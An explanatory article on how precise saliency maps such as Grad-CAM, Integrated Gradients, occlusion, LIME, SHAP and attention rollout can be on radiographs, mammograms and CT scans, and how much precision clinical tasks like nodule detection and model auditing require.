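# How precise saliency maps must be for medical diagnosis, and whether current methods are precise enough

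## What is a saliency map, and why does its precision matter?

A saliency map is a heat map of the regions of an image that most influenced a model's output. In medicine, the image may be a radiograph, a mammogram, or a slice of a CT or MRI scan. The model is usually a classifier, a program that returns a score for whether a finding is present but does not give its location. A finding is an abnormality that a radiologist would report, such as a nodule (a small round spot in the lung) or fluid around the lung. The software overlays the map on the image in colour, so a doctor sees both the score and the highlighted regions.

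Saliency maps originated outside medicine. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* (2024) traces them to Simonyan and colleagues, who used gradients (how fast a classifier's score changes as each pixel changes) to show which parts of an image affected the classifier's output. Radiology adopted them because a score alone gives a doctor little to check. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, compares such a score to a pathology report that reads only "Malignant, confidence: 94%", and describes saliency maps as the field's most widely used explanation method.

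A saliency map's precision is how closely the area it highlights matches the relevant region of the image. This differs from precision in statistics, which is the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct. A map that highlights half a lung and one that highlights a coin-sized spot may both cover the same nodule, but the smaller area is much more useful to a doctor. Which region is relevant depends on what the doctor wants the map for.

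### From radiograph to score to heat map

A frontal chest radiograph might show a small nodule near the top of one lung. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) describes in full a classifier that could process this image, a DenseNet-121, which is a common kind of convolutional network. It works on a grid of brightness values, so the software first shrinks the radiograph to 320 by 320 pixels, each with one of 256 shades of grey. This gives the classifier 102,400 numbers.

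A convolutional network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters across the grid, and each filter responds strongly wherever a particular local pattern occurs. The pattern is typically an edge in the early layers and something more complex in the later ones. Training produces the filters. It starts with filters already shaped by earlier training on everyday photographs and adjusts them little by little until the scores match the labels as well as possible, in this case on 76,491 radiographs. From layer to layer, the grid gets coarser and the patterns more numerous. By the end, the radiograph has become 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells, each recording where one pattern occurs and how strongly.

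At this point the network discards the positions. It averages each grid to a single number, multiplies the 1,024 averages by a set of weights that belongs to "nodule", and adds up the results together with a constant:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*a*₁₀₂₄

Here *a*₁ is the average of the first grid, *w*₁ is its weight for "nodule", and *b* is the constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1. The software scores thirteen other findings from the same averages, using a different set of weights for each. It flags a nodule if the nodule score exceeds a threshold the developers set beforehand.

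Suppose one of the grids has the value 50 in the cell over the nodule and zero in the other 99. Its average is 0.5, and it would be the same if the 50 were over the opposite lung or the patient's shoulder, so the score doesn't show which part of the image produced it. To find out, the software must go back to a stage before the averaging, or all the way to the pixels, and calculate which places contributed most to that score. Grad-CAM, a very common method, goes back to the last set of grids. The result is a new grid of numbers, which the software stretches to the size of the radiograph and colours in.

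Vision transformers, the other main family of classifiers, compute their scores differently. The one that Chapagai and colleagues trained cuts the same 320-by-320 image into 400 square patches and turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers, known as a token. A mechanism called attention then updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. A patch at the base of the lung can affect the token for a patch at the top in a single step, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time. An extra token, which corresponds to no patch, gathers information from the whole image, and the network computes its fourteen scores from that token alone. As in a convolutional network, the scores have no position. But a transformer has no final stack of grids to average, so a method designed for convolutional networks needs some adaptation to work on one.

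### Labels without locations

It would be simpler to train a model to give positions from the start, but that requires radiographs on which radiologists have marked every abnormality, and these are scarce. Written reports are abundant in hospitals. The dataset paper *ChestX-ray8* (2017) used a language-processing program to extract labels for eight diseases from the reports for 108,948 frontal radiographs from 32,717 patients. These labels are image-level, meaning that each applies to the radiograph as a whole. Qiu (2026) writes in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that the record for a study shows an effusion (fluid around the lung) "with nothing said about where".

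The successor to that collection, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 radiographs labelled for fourteen findings. Researchers still train on it, and it supplied the training images for the classifier above. Qiu counts 984 boxes, for eight of the findings, on 880 of the radiographs, which is less than 1% of the dataset. All 880 belong to the official test set, so a classifier that follows the official split is trained without any boxes. Researchers compare a saliency map against a reference outline, which is a radiologist's marking of the finding, either a box like these or a contour that follows the edge more closely. A reference outline is a human judgement. In ChestX-ray14, one radiologist drew each box after seeing the label that the program had extracted.

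Training on image-level labels rewards only a correct score. If the lead marker that a radiographer places on the film predicts the label as well as the nodule does, training does not favour the nodule over the marker. A heat map, made after training, is an attempt to find out what the model learned to use.

Not every commercial product fits this description. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a widely tested program for chest radiographs, gives a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, including nodules, and a heat map of their location. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built and tested the program, and mentions that five radiologists labelled radiographs with the type and exact location of each abnormality. When a model has learned from labelled locations, its developers may have trained it to produce the heat map, so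 evidence about maps from ordinary classifiers does not automatically apply to that map, or vice versa.

### What people want from a map

The simplest use of a saliency map is to point a doctor to a finding. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with primary care doctors at a public clinic in Singapore, who saw Lunit's heat map next to a table of scores, often before any radiologist had reported on the film. One doctor liked the heat map because it "tends to focus your attention". Another was puzzled by films with many abnormalities, on which "the whole heat map lights up", and could not make a decision. A vague map leaves the doctor to search the whole lung, and a misplaced one draws attention to healthy tissue while a nodule a few centimetres away goes unexamined.

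A saliency map can also reassure people that the classifier's score is based on disease. Someone deciding whether to buy the software, or whether to believe its output, sees the highlighted area over the nodule and concludes that the classifier has detected what a radiologist would. Here an imprecise map does a different kind of harm, because a highlight over most of the chest will cover the nodule whatever the classifier used, and so it reassures people about good and bad models alike. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) describes an "illusion of interpretability", in which the map's agreement with clinical intuition hides how fragile the model is.

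Saliency maps are also supposed to help doctors notice when a particular output is wrong. Classifiers often do worse at hospitals that didn't supply their training images, and Chapagai and colleagues call many of the resulting errors silent because the wrong outputs look as confident as correct ones. The hospital therefore displays a heat map with every prediction, assuming that the doctor will notice when it highlights the wrong place and overrule the software. This works only if maps for wrong outputs look different from maps for correct ones. If the map highlights a false nodule as neatly as a real one, doctors will accept the error and take the map as further evidence for it. If maps for correct outputs highlight the wrong places, doctors will reject good results.

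The fourth use is auditing the model. A developer or hospital inspects maps from many images for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the data but are not signs of the disease. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recounts the standard example, a classifier for pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) that relies on the chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat the condition. Such a classifier can score very well on old images but fail on untreated patients, who are the patients it should find. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists other shortcuts: the marker for the patient's left side, which can reveal the hospital or ward; pacemakers and lines; age, sex and body size; and, less familiar, other diseases that often occur with the one in question.

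A coarse saliency map cannot separate a thin object, such as a chest drain, from the lung behind it, so a model that uses the drain as a shortcut can go undetected. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) illustrates this with two maps of the same classifier. Both highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart, but the finer map also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. Greater precision does not expose every shortcut, though, because signs of age and build are spread across the whole radiograph and no map can isolate them.

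### Localization and faithfulness

A saliency map can be accurate in two separate ways. Localization is how well its bright region agrees with the reference outline, which is tested by comparing the map with a radiologist's drawing. Faithfulness is how well the map marks the pixels on which the model's output depends, wherever they lie. Testing faithfulness requires changing the model or its input. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) defines it by whether the regions that a map ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention, such as covering them up.

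A well-known set of brain scans contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour, each outlined by experienced radiologists. Many groups have trained classifiers on it to name the tumour type. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, showed that a classifier can do this with high accuracy "even with no information regarding the tumour itself". (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer.) They attribute this to a radiologist's choice of which slices to include. For instance, a pituitary tumour sits at the base of the brain, so a slice that shows it well tends to contain different bone and tissue from a slice that shows a tumour higher up, and a classifier can use those surroundings to identify the type.

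Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a tumour's surroundings, and two saliency maps try to show what it used. The first highlights the tumour and matches its outline. A radiologist would approve of this map, but it is wrong about what produced the score. The second highlights bone and normal brain well away from the tumour. It locates the tumour poorly but correctly shows what the classifier used, and a reader who believed it would discover that the classifier is unfit for patients. Most readers would probably conclude instead that the map was faulty. In another case they might be right, because a poor map of a good classifier can look the same. Comparing a map with the tumour's outline therefore cannot show whether the map or the classifier is at fault.

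Language processing researchers have met this problem too. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* takes a similar view of plausible but unfaithful heat maps, because nobody can tell them from faithful ones by looking.

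A saliency map used to point a doctor to a nodule needs good localization but not faithfulness, because a well-placed mark helps the doctor find the nodule however the software arrived at it. A map used to audit a classifier needs faithfulness, and the reference outline hardly matters. A map that always fell on the tumour would be worthless to an auditor if it did so even for a classifier that detects drains. Maps used for reassurance or warning need both properties, because these uses require comparing where the classifier's evidence lies with where the disease lies. The map must be faithful for that comparison to mean anything, and fine enough to show whether the evidence falls on the nodule or on the rib next to it.

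## How fine a detail can each method show?

At the 320 by 320 pixels that Chapagai and colleagues used, each pixel of a chest film 350 mm wide and 430 mm high covers 1.1 by 1.3 mm, so a round nodule 6 mm across occupies about 19 of the 102,400 pixels. No saliency map can show detail finer than one of these pixels, because the classifier never receives it. Other scans lose detail in the same way. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, which compares methods on brain MRI and chest radiographs, describes classifiers that work on MRI slices reduced from 512 by 512 pixels to 225 by 225, about a fifth as many, mainly to save computing.

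Most saliency maps are much coarser than the classifier's input image. Their resolution depends on which network layer the method uses, or on how much of the image it covers up at a time.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

The DenseNet-121 described earlier averages its last 10 by 10 grids before it applies the weights for "nodule". Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, proposed applying the same weights before the averaging, while the positions still exist. They named the result a class activation map. If *A*ₖ(*p*) is the value of grid *k* in cell *p*, the map's value in that cell is

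*M*(*p*) = *w*₁*A*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*A*₂(*p*) + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*A*₁₀₂₄(*p*)

In the earlier example, one grid had the value 50 in the cell over the nodule and zero elsewhere. That grid adds 50 times its weight to that cell of the map and nothing to the other 99. Each finding has its own weights, so it has its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues' map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and their map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below.

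This works only for networks that end in averaging and one set of weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by calculating the weights from gradients. The gradient ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*) is how fast the class score *z* changes as the value of grid *k* in cell *p* changes. Grad-CAM averages it over all *N* cells to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative results to zero:

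αₖ = (1/*N*) Σₚ ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*)

*L*(*p*) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ(*p*))

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because those cells probably belong to other categories, and without this step their maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. In a DenseNet-121 the gradient is *w*ₖ/*N* in every cell, so Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by *N*, without the negative values. Chapagai and colleagues checked this on eight radiographs. After rescaling, the two calculations agreed to within 0.00002 on maps that peaked at about 31.

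Grad-CAM takes little computation, since it needs only one run of the network and part of a backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. Chapagai and colleagues got the maps for all fourteen findings from a single run of their DenseNet-121.

The drawback is that each cell covers a large area. With ten columns across 350 mm and ten rows down 430 mm, each cell is 35 by 43 mm, or about 1,500 square millimetres. The 6 mm nodule has an area of 28 square millimetres and fills about 2% of its cell. The rest of the cell contains normal lung and ribs, but the map has only one value for the whole cell. This limits how precisely the map can show where the nodule is. The network can still detect the nodule, because its earlier layers work on finer grids and can pass on a strong response to something small. A cell's value also depends on parts of the image outside the cell, because filters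 overlap from layer to layer.

Before a doctor sees the map, software stretches its grid of 100 cells to the size of the radiograph, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. The averaging produces a smooth blob whose rounded edge can look like a careful outline, but all 102,400 pixel values come from the original 100, and interpolation adds no information about the patient. The blob's brightest point falls at the centre of a cell, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. If the nodule lies in the corner of the correct cell, the brightest point is 28 mm from it.

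Grad-CAM does better on mammograms. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, trained three convolutional networks on mammograms and reports Grad-CAM cells of about 6 mm. Such networks usually shrink the image 32-fold in each direction, as DenseNet-121 does, so the input pixels were probably about 0.2 mm wide. A round lesion 6 mm across would fill nearly 80% of a cell. A Grad-CAM map can also mark a cluster of calcifications, the tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of breast cancer, but its cells are too large to separate the specks.

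A 3D scan makes the problem worse. Suppose a 3D network reduces a chest CT scan measuring 350 by 350 by 300 mm to a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. Each cell is then 35 by 35 by 30 mm, and a spherical nodule 6 mm across fills 0.3% of it. Developers can avoid the coarse third dimension by running a 2D classifier on one slice at a time, but the classifier then scores each slice without using the ones above and below it.

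### Sharp and diffuse maps with the same score

In a network that ends in averaging, the class activation map and the score have an exact relationship. The average of grid *k* is *a*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σₚ *A*ₖ(*p*). Substituting this into the formula for the score gives

*z* − *b* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σₚ Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σₚ *M*(*p*)

and therefore

Σₚ *M*(*p*) = *N*(*z* − *b*)

Before any clipping, the map's values add up to the number of cells times the difference between the score and its constant. Zhou and colleagues gave a version of this for networks that add up the cells instead of averaging them and have no constant.

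In a network with a 2 by 2 grid of cells, one radiograph could produce the map (4, 0, 0, 0) and another (1, 1, 1, 1). Both maps add up to 4, so *z* − *b* is 1 for each and the classifier gives the two radiographs the same score. The first map highlights one quarter of the image, but the second is uniform, so it highlights no region. A confident score therefore doesn't imply a precise map. Training doesn't favour the precise map either, because it rewards both maps equally.

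Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map only rearranges in space the evidence that the score already summarizes, so it is not an independent measurement of the decision. A doctor who sees a high score and a bright map therefore has one piece of evidence, not two. The position of the bright area does add information, as the 2 by 2 example shows, but this does not establish that it helps to identify errors.

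Grad-CAM replaces negative values with zero, which can change the map's total. For example, a map of (6, −2, 0, 0) adds up to 4, but Grad-CAM displays it as (6, 0, 0, 0), which adds up to 6. The doctor does not see that one quarter of the image counted against the finding.

### Values for single pixels

A method can also compute gradients all the way back to the image, which gives a value for every pixel. The oldest saliency maps used this plain gradient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates a flaw in it with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns *x* no importance, although *x* alone raised the output. Similarly, once a nodule on a radiograph is conspicuous enough to bring the classifier's score close to its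 maximum, making the nodule brighter may hardly change the score, so the plain gradient over it can be close to zero.

This example violates a requirement they call "sensitivity", under which an input must get a nonzero value if changing it alone changes the output. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* states that all its methods, including the plain gradient, satisfy sensitivity, but the example shows that the plain gradient does not.

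Integrated Gradients, their alternative, starts from a baseline image *x*′, usually black, and brightens it in *m* small steps until it becomes the real image *x*. At each step it calculates the gradient for every pixel. If *F* is the classifier's output, pixel *i* gets the value

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × (1/*m*) Σₛ ∂*F*/∂*x*ᵢ at *x*′ + (*s*/*m*)(*x* − *x*′), for *s* = 1 to *m*

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the difference from the baseline, 2, gives *x* a value of 1, the whole change in the output. With enough steps, the values of all the pixels always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real image and for the baseline, a property called completeness.

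Users can also check completeness to see whether *m*, the number of steps, is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total. Jaheen aimed for the same 5% margin on mammograms and used 64 to 512 steps. Each step needs a full forward and backward pass, so one map can take several hundred times as much computation as a Grad-CAM map.

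The smallest detail a method can show is one pixel, which is 1.1 by 1.3 mm on the chest film. Detail this fine can reveal things that a coarse grid cannot. On a retinal photograph of a patient with diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found values concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions. The values were positive around the edges and negative inside, so they inferred that the network was using the boundary of each lesion.

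But pixel-level maps are noisy. Nothing in the calculation makes neighbouring pixels get similar values, so the map tends to look like scattered specks. The 6 mm nodule covers 19 of 102,400 pixels, and a single stray bright pixel elsewhere can move the brightest point off it. Jaheen smoothed every map over 1 mm before looking for the brightest point. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies. XRAI adds up pixel values over whole regions and ranks the regions, which makes the map easier to read but loses the pixel-level detail.

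Integrated Gradients with a black baseline will tend to understate a pneumothorax, because air is dark on a radiograph. The formula multiplies each gradient by *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′, so any black pixel gets an attribution of zero, however much the classifier depends on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight path always gives interchangeable inputs equal credit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, accepts several such proofs but notes that each one fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs don't show that a black image is the right starting point for the path.

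### Covering up parts of the image

Occlusion requires no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The output fell sharply where the square covered something the classifier relied on. The finest detail this method can show is roughly the size of the square. Smaller steps give more closely spaced readings, but each reading still reflects everything under the square. Jaheen moved a 12.5 mm window in 6 mm steps.

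Halving the side of the square quadruples the number of times the network must run. Covering the chest film with 32-pixel squares laid edge to edge takes 100 runs and gives a map as coarse as Grad-CAM's. Using 5-pixel squares, which each cover 5.5 by 6.7 mm, about the size of the nodule, takes 4,096 runs.

Small squares also give weaker signals. Fluid around the lung can cover much of the lower chest, so hiding a few millimetres of it leaves plenty for the classifier to use. The output then barely changes wherever the square is placed, and the map is mostly noise. The best square size depends on the size of the finding, which the user doesn't know beforehand.

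The square itself can also affect the result. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the face of a Pomeranian that had a ball with it, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may fall simply because the network has never seen an image with a piece missing. A grey patch in a dark lung, for example, could look like a nodule. Jaheen blurred the window instead of filling it with grey, which alters the image less, but a blurred patch is not normal tissue either.

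LIME covers many pieces at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and cover random combinations of them. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from which superpixels are visible:

*g*(*s*) = φ₀ + φ₁*s*₁ + φ₂*s*₂ + … + φ_M *s*_M

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if superpixel *i* is visible and 0 if it is covered, and *M* is the number of superpixels. LIME chooses the values φ that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(*s*)(*f*(*s*) − *g*(*s*))², with a limit on how many superpixels may have a nonzero value. The classifier's real output is *f*(*s*), and the weight π(*s*) is larger for altered images that resemble the original. The software then colours each superpixel by its φ.

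The smallest area LIME can mark is one superpixel. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) gives the default number of superpixels as 50. Fifty equal superpixels on the chest film would cover 3,010 square millimetres each, twice the area of a Grad-CAM cell, and the nodule would fill less than 1% of one. LIME's map looks sharper than Grad-CAM's because superpixels follow visible edges such as ribs and the border of the heart, but those edges come from dividing the image, which LIME does before running the classifier. *LIMEcraft* (2021), whose developers worked with medical images, reports that noise can greatly change the superpixels and therefore the areas LIME marks. It lets the user draw the superpixels by hand instead, but the user must already know where to look.

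In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one output of an image network. Hardware has improved, but LIME still has to run the network about a thousand times for each image. Chapagai and colleagues limited LIME and SHAP to 500 radiographs per hospital because of the computation required.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, uses the same kind of formula but takes the values from game theory. A piece of the image gets its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which one could reveal the pieces:

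φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of pieces that leaves out *i*. Lundberg and Lee show that only these values satisfy three conditions: the values add up to the output, an absent piece gets zero, and a piece's value never falls if the model changes so that the piece contributes more. Exact calculation is infeasible for images because even fifty superpixels have about 10¹⁵ combinations, and each additional piece doubles that number. Kernel SHAP, their approximation, is LIME with different weights, so it has the same smallest unit as LIME if it uses the same superpixels.

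Chapagai and colleagues used expected gradients, a version that works on pixels. It in effect averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, for which they used 50 real radiographs. This reduces the problem with black pixels, but the maps are noisy for the same reasons as before, especially when there are few samples. They took 100 samples per map.

Even without noise, two well-founded methods can disagree about a pixel. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, and the first input rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the game-theory method gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". A single pixel's value therefore depends partly on a convention for sharing credit, which more computing power would not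 change.

### Vision transformers

Chapagai and colleagues' vision transformer divides the chest film into 400 patches, each 17.5 by 21.5 mm. Each patch covers a quarter of the area of a DenseNet-121 cell, and the nodule fills 7.5% of a patch. A map that gives one value per patch cannot show detail smaller than a patch.

The obvious candidate for such a map is attention itself. The weights with which each layer mixes the tokens form a table of 401 rows and 401 columns. A table from one layer isn't enough, because the tokens have already exchanged information in the layers before it. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which multiplies the tables together. A transformer calculates several attention tables side by side in each layer, so rollout first averages them into one table *A*. It then mixes this half and half with the identity matrix *I*,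 to allow for the part of each token that passes through the layer unchanged:

*Â* = 0.5*A* + 0.5*I*

Rollout multiplies all the *Â* tables to estimate how much each patch contributes to the extra token that produces the scores. Attention flow, an alternative from the same paper, treats the tables as a network of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each patch. Rollout is faster because its computation grows with the square of the number of tokens, rather than the fourth power.

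Rollout has a serious drawback for medical use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest. A classifier for fourteen findings would therefore produce the same map for all of them, whether a doctor asked about a nodule or the heart. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a token can also receive a lot of attention without mattering for the final class, and that rollout ignores the nonlinear steps between layers.

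Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each finding. Chapagai and colleagues applied it to the patch tokens that enter a transformer's last attention layer, treating each of a token's 768 numbers as a cell in its own 20 by 20 grid. The cells were smaller than those of DenseNet-121, but the maps were vaguer. The researchers scored each map by dividing the share of the map inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so a uniform map scores 1. For findings that the classifiers flagged, the median score was 1.55 to 1.67 for DenseNet-121 and 0.98 to 1.21 for the transformer, depending on the hospital and on whether the flag was correct. The transformer probably scored lower because attention had already mixed its tokens many times, so the token for one patch also held information from distant parts of the image.

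*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) presents a method for transformers that passes the score for one class backwards layer by layer, dividing it among the tokens by rules that keep the total constant and account for attention and for connections that skip layers. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) illustrates how this method differs from rollout and Grad-CAM with a photograph of two dogs of different classes. Rollout and Grad-CAM highlighted both dogs when the network had predicted only one, while this method picked out the right one. It may well do better than Grad-CAM on radiographs too, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test it, and its map still starts out with one value per patch.

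### Finer maps from the same classifier

Several methods try to improve on Grad-CAM without retraining the network. The name of one of them, HiResCAM, suggests a higher resolution, but its map has the same number of cells. It skips the averaging of the gradients and multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

*H*(*p*) = Σₖ [∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ(*p*)] × *A*ₖ(*p*)

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, while HiResCAM uses each cell's own gradient. Averaging can assign importance to the wrong cells in networks where the position of a pattern affects the score. In a DenseNet-121, the gradient is the same in every cell of a feature map (*w*ₖ/*N*), so averaging doesn't change it, and the two methods give the same map apart from the clipping of negative values.

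Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM also keep the same grids and change only their weights. To get the weights, ScoreCAM masks the image with each grid in turn and runs the classifier on the result, which takes 1,024 runs for a DenseNet-121. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* tested these variants by blurring an image, restoring the map's highest-ranked pixels first, and recording how soon the classifier recovered. ScoreCAM and XRAI did best on its accuracy measure. On a second measure, based on the classifier's probability for the class, random maps sometimes beat the established methods, so the result is weak support for any of them. The test also doesn't measure how small a detail a map can show.

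Guided Grad-CAM produces finer-looking maps by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it by guided backpropagation, a modified gradient with a value for every pixel. Selvaraju and colleagues could see the stripes of a tiger cat in the result, but they also report that guided backpropagation looks nearly identical for every class. On a radiograph, the Grad-CAM map for "nodule" would highlight a region of several centimetres, and guided backpropagation would fill it with rib edges and vessels that would look much the same for any other finding.

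Another approach is to compute Grad-CAM from an earlier layer, where the grid is finer, or to combine maps from several layers. With a 320-pixel image, DenseNet-121 has grids of 20 by 20 and 40 by 40 cells before the final one. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was much worse at separating classes at earlier layers, which respond to simpler patterns. Combining layers is a compromise. The last layer identifies the finding and the earlier ones sharpen its edges, but they can also sharpen the edges of anything else in the same coarse cell.

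Larger images avoid that compromise. The table shows what each option would do for the 350 by 430 mm film.

| DenseNet-121 layer and image size | Grid | Cell on the film | Share of a cell that a 6 mm nodule fills | Pixels to process, relative to 320 × 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, 320 × 320 | 10 × 10 | 35 × 43 mm | 2% | 1 |
| Third block, 320 × 320 | 20 × 20 | 17.5 × 21.5 mm | 8% | 1 |
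| Second block, 320 × 320 | 40 × 40 | 8.8 × 10.8 mm | 30% | 1 |
| Last layer, 1,024 × 1,024 | 32 × 32 | 10.9 × 13.4 mm | 19% | 10 |
| Last layer, 1,888 × 2,304 | 59 × 72 | 5.9 × 6.0 mm | 80% | 42 |

The computing time of a convolutional network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, but a transformer's attention tables grow much faster. With the same 16-pixel patches, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches, and each table has about 100 times as many entries as at the lower resolution. A hospital also can't simply feed larger images to its existing classifier. The filters were trained to detect a nodule when it is five pixels wide, and at 1,024 pixels the same nodule is about three times as wide, so the developers would have to retrain the network.

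Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit of a finer grid on everyday photographs. They removed the last layers of a network called GoogLeNet, which changed its final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 cells, then added one new layer and retrained the network. They drew a box around the brightest region of the map for each of the network's five best guesses, and counted an error if no guess had both the right label and a good enough box. The error rate fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. The finer grid is probably the main reason, as Zhou and colleagues believe, although the added layer and the retraining may have contributed. The network also became slightly worse at naming the object, with the correct label missing from its five best guesses in 13.2% of photographs, up from 11.3%.

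## How precise must a map be for each clinical task?

The finer grid that Zhou and colleagues tested lowered the error rate on everyday photographs by about six percentage points. Whether such a gain would help a patient depends on how the doctor uses the map. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a trade-press article, describes a 2026 framework by Savage and colleagues in which developers start with technical robustness and then match the explanation to the clinical task.

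One way to estimate how precise a map must be for a task is to measure the distance between the places the doctor has to tell apart. Suppose a nodule lies 10 mm from a spot where two ribs cross on the film, and a doctor wants to know which of the two produced the classifier's score. If the map's brightest point is never more than 4 mm off, it always lies nearer to the right one, but if it can be 6 mm off, it may lie nearer to the wrong one. In general, the error has to be less than half the distance between the two places. In medical images, that distance can range from less than a millimetre to most of the width of the chest.

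### How large are the findings?

The best-known size threshold for lung nodules in clinical guidance is 6 mm. The Fleischner Society (2017), an international group of chest imaging specialists, advises no routine follow-up for a single solid nodule under 6 mm in a low-risk patient. A nodule of 6 to 8 mm calls for another CT scan after 6 to 12 months. Above 8 mm, doctors should consider an earlier CT scan, a PET/CT scan or a tissue sample. Masci, Giuliani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* that the society raised the minimum size for follow-up from 4 mm to spare patients follow-up when the chance of cancer is below 1%. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors, still uses the same thresholds.

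The guideline covers nodules found by chance on CT in adults aged 35 or older. It excludes lung cancer screening, patients with a known cancer and patients with weakened immune systems. It addresses which nodules need follow-up, not which ones a radiologist can see. Nodules of 6 mm are easy to miss on a chest radiograph, so a saliency map that could mark them there would exceed what most doctors expect of the radiograph itself. For a CT scan, 6 mm is a reasonable minimum size that a map should be able to mark.

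The specks of calcium in the breast that radiologists call microcalcifications are much smaller, generally well under 1 mm across. A 0.5 mm speck would be two or three pixels wide in the images that Jaheen's networks probably received, and it would fill about 0.5% of the area of a 6 mm Grad-CAM cell. Radiologists judge these specks by both shape and grouping, so a map that marks only the group can't show which specks look suspicious.

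For some diseases, the precision a map needs is better defined by anatomy than by length. Distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases, usually affects one or two muscle groups in a given MRI slice, so a map needs to separate a diseased muscle from its healthy neighbour. The precision this requires in millimetres varies from leg to leg. Fluid around the lung can fill the lower third of one side of the chest, so a map must first show the correct side.

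### What error does each task tolerate?

Ordering the reading list doesn't require a map, because the software ranks scans by their scores. US regulators treat such software separately from software that marks the location of a finding. But if the hospital displays the map, the radiologist will probably use it to look for the finding, which requires a more precise map.

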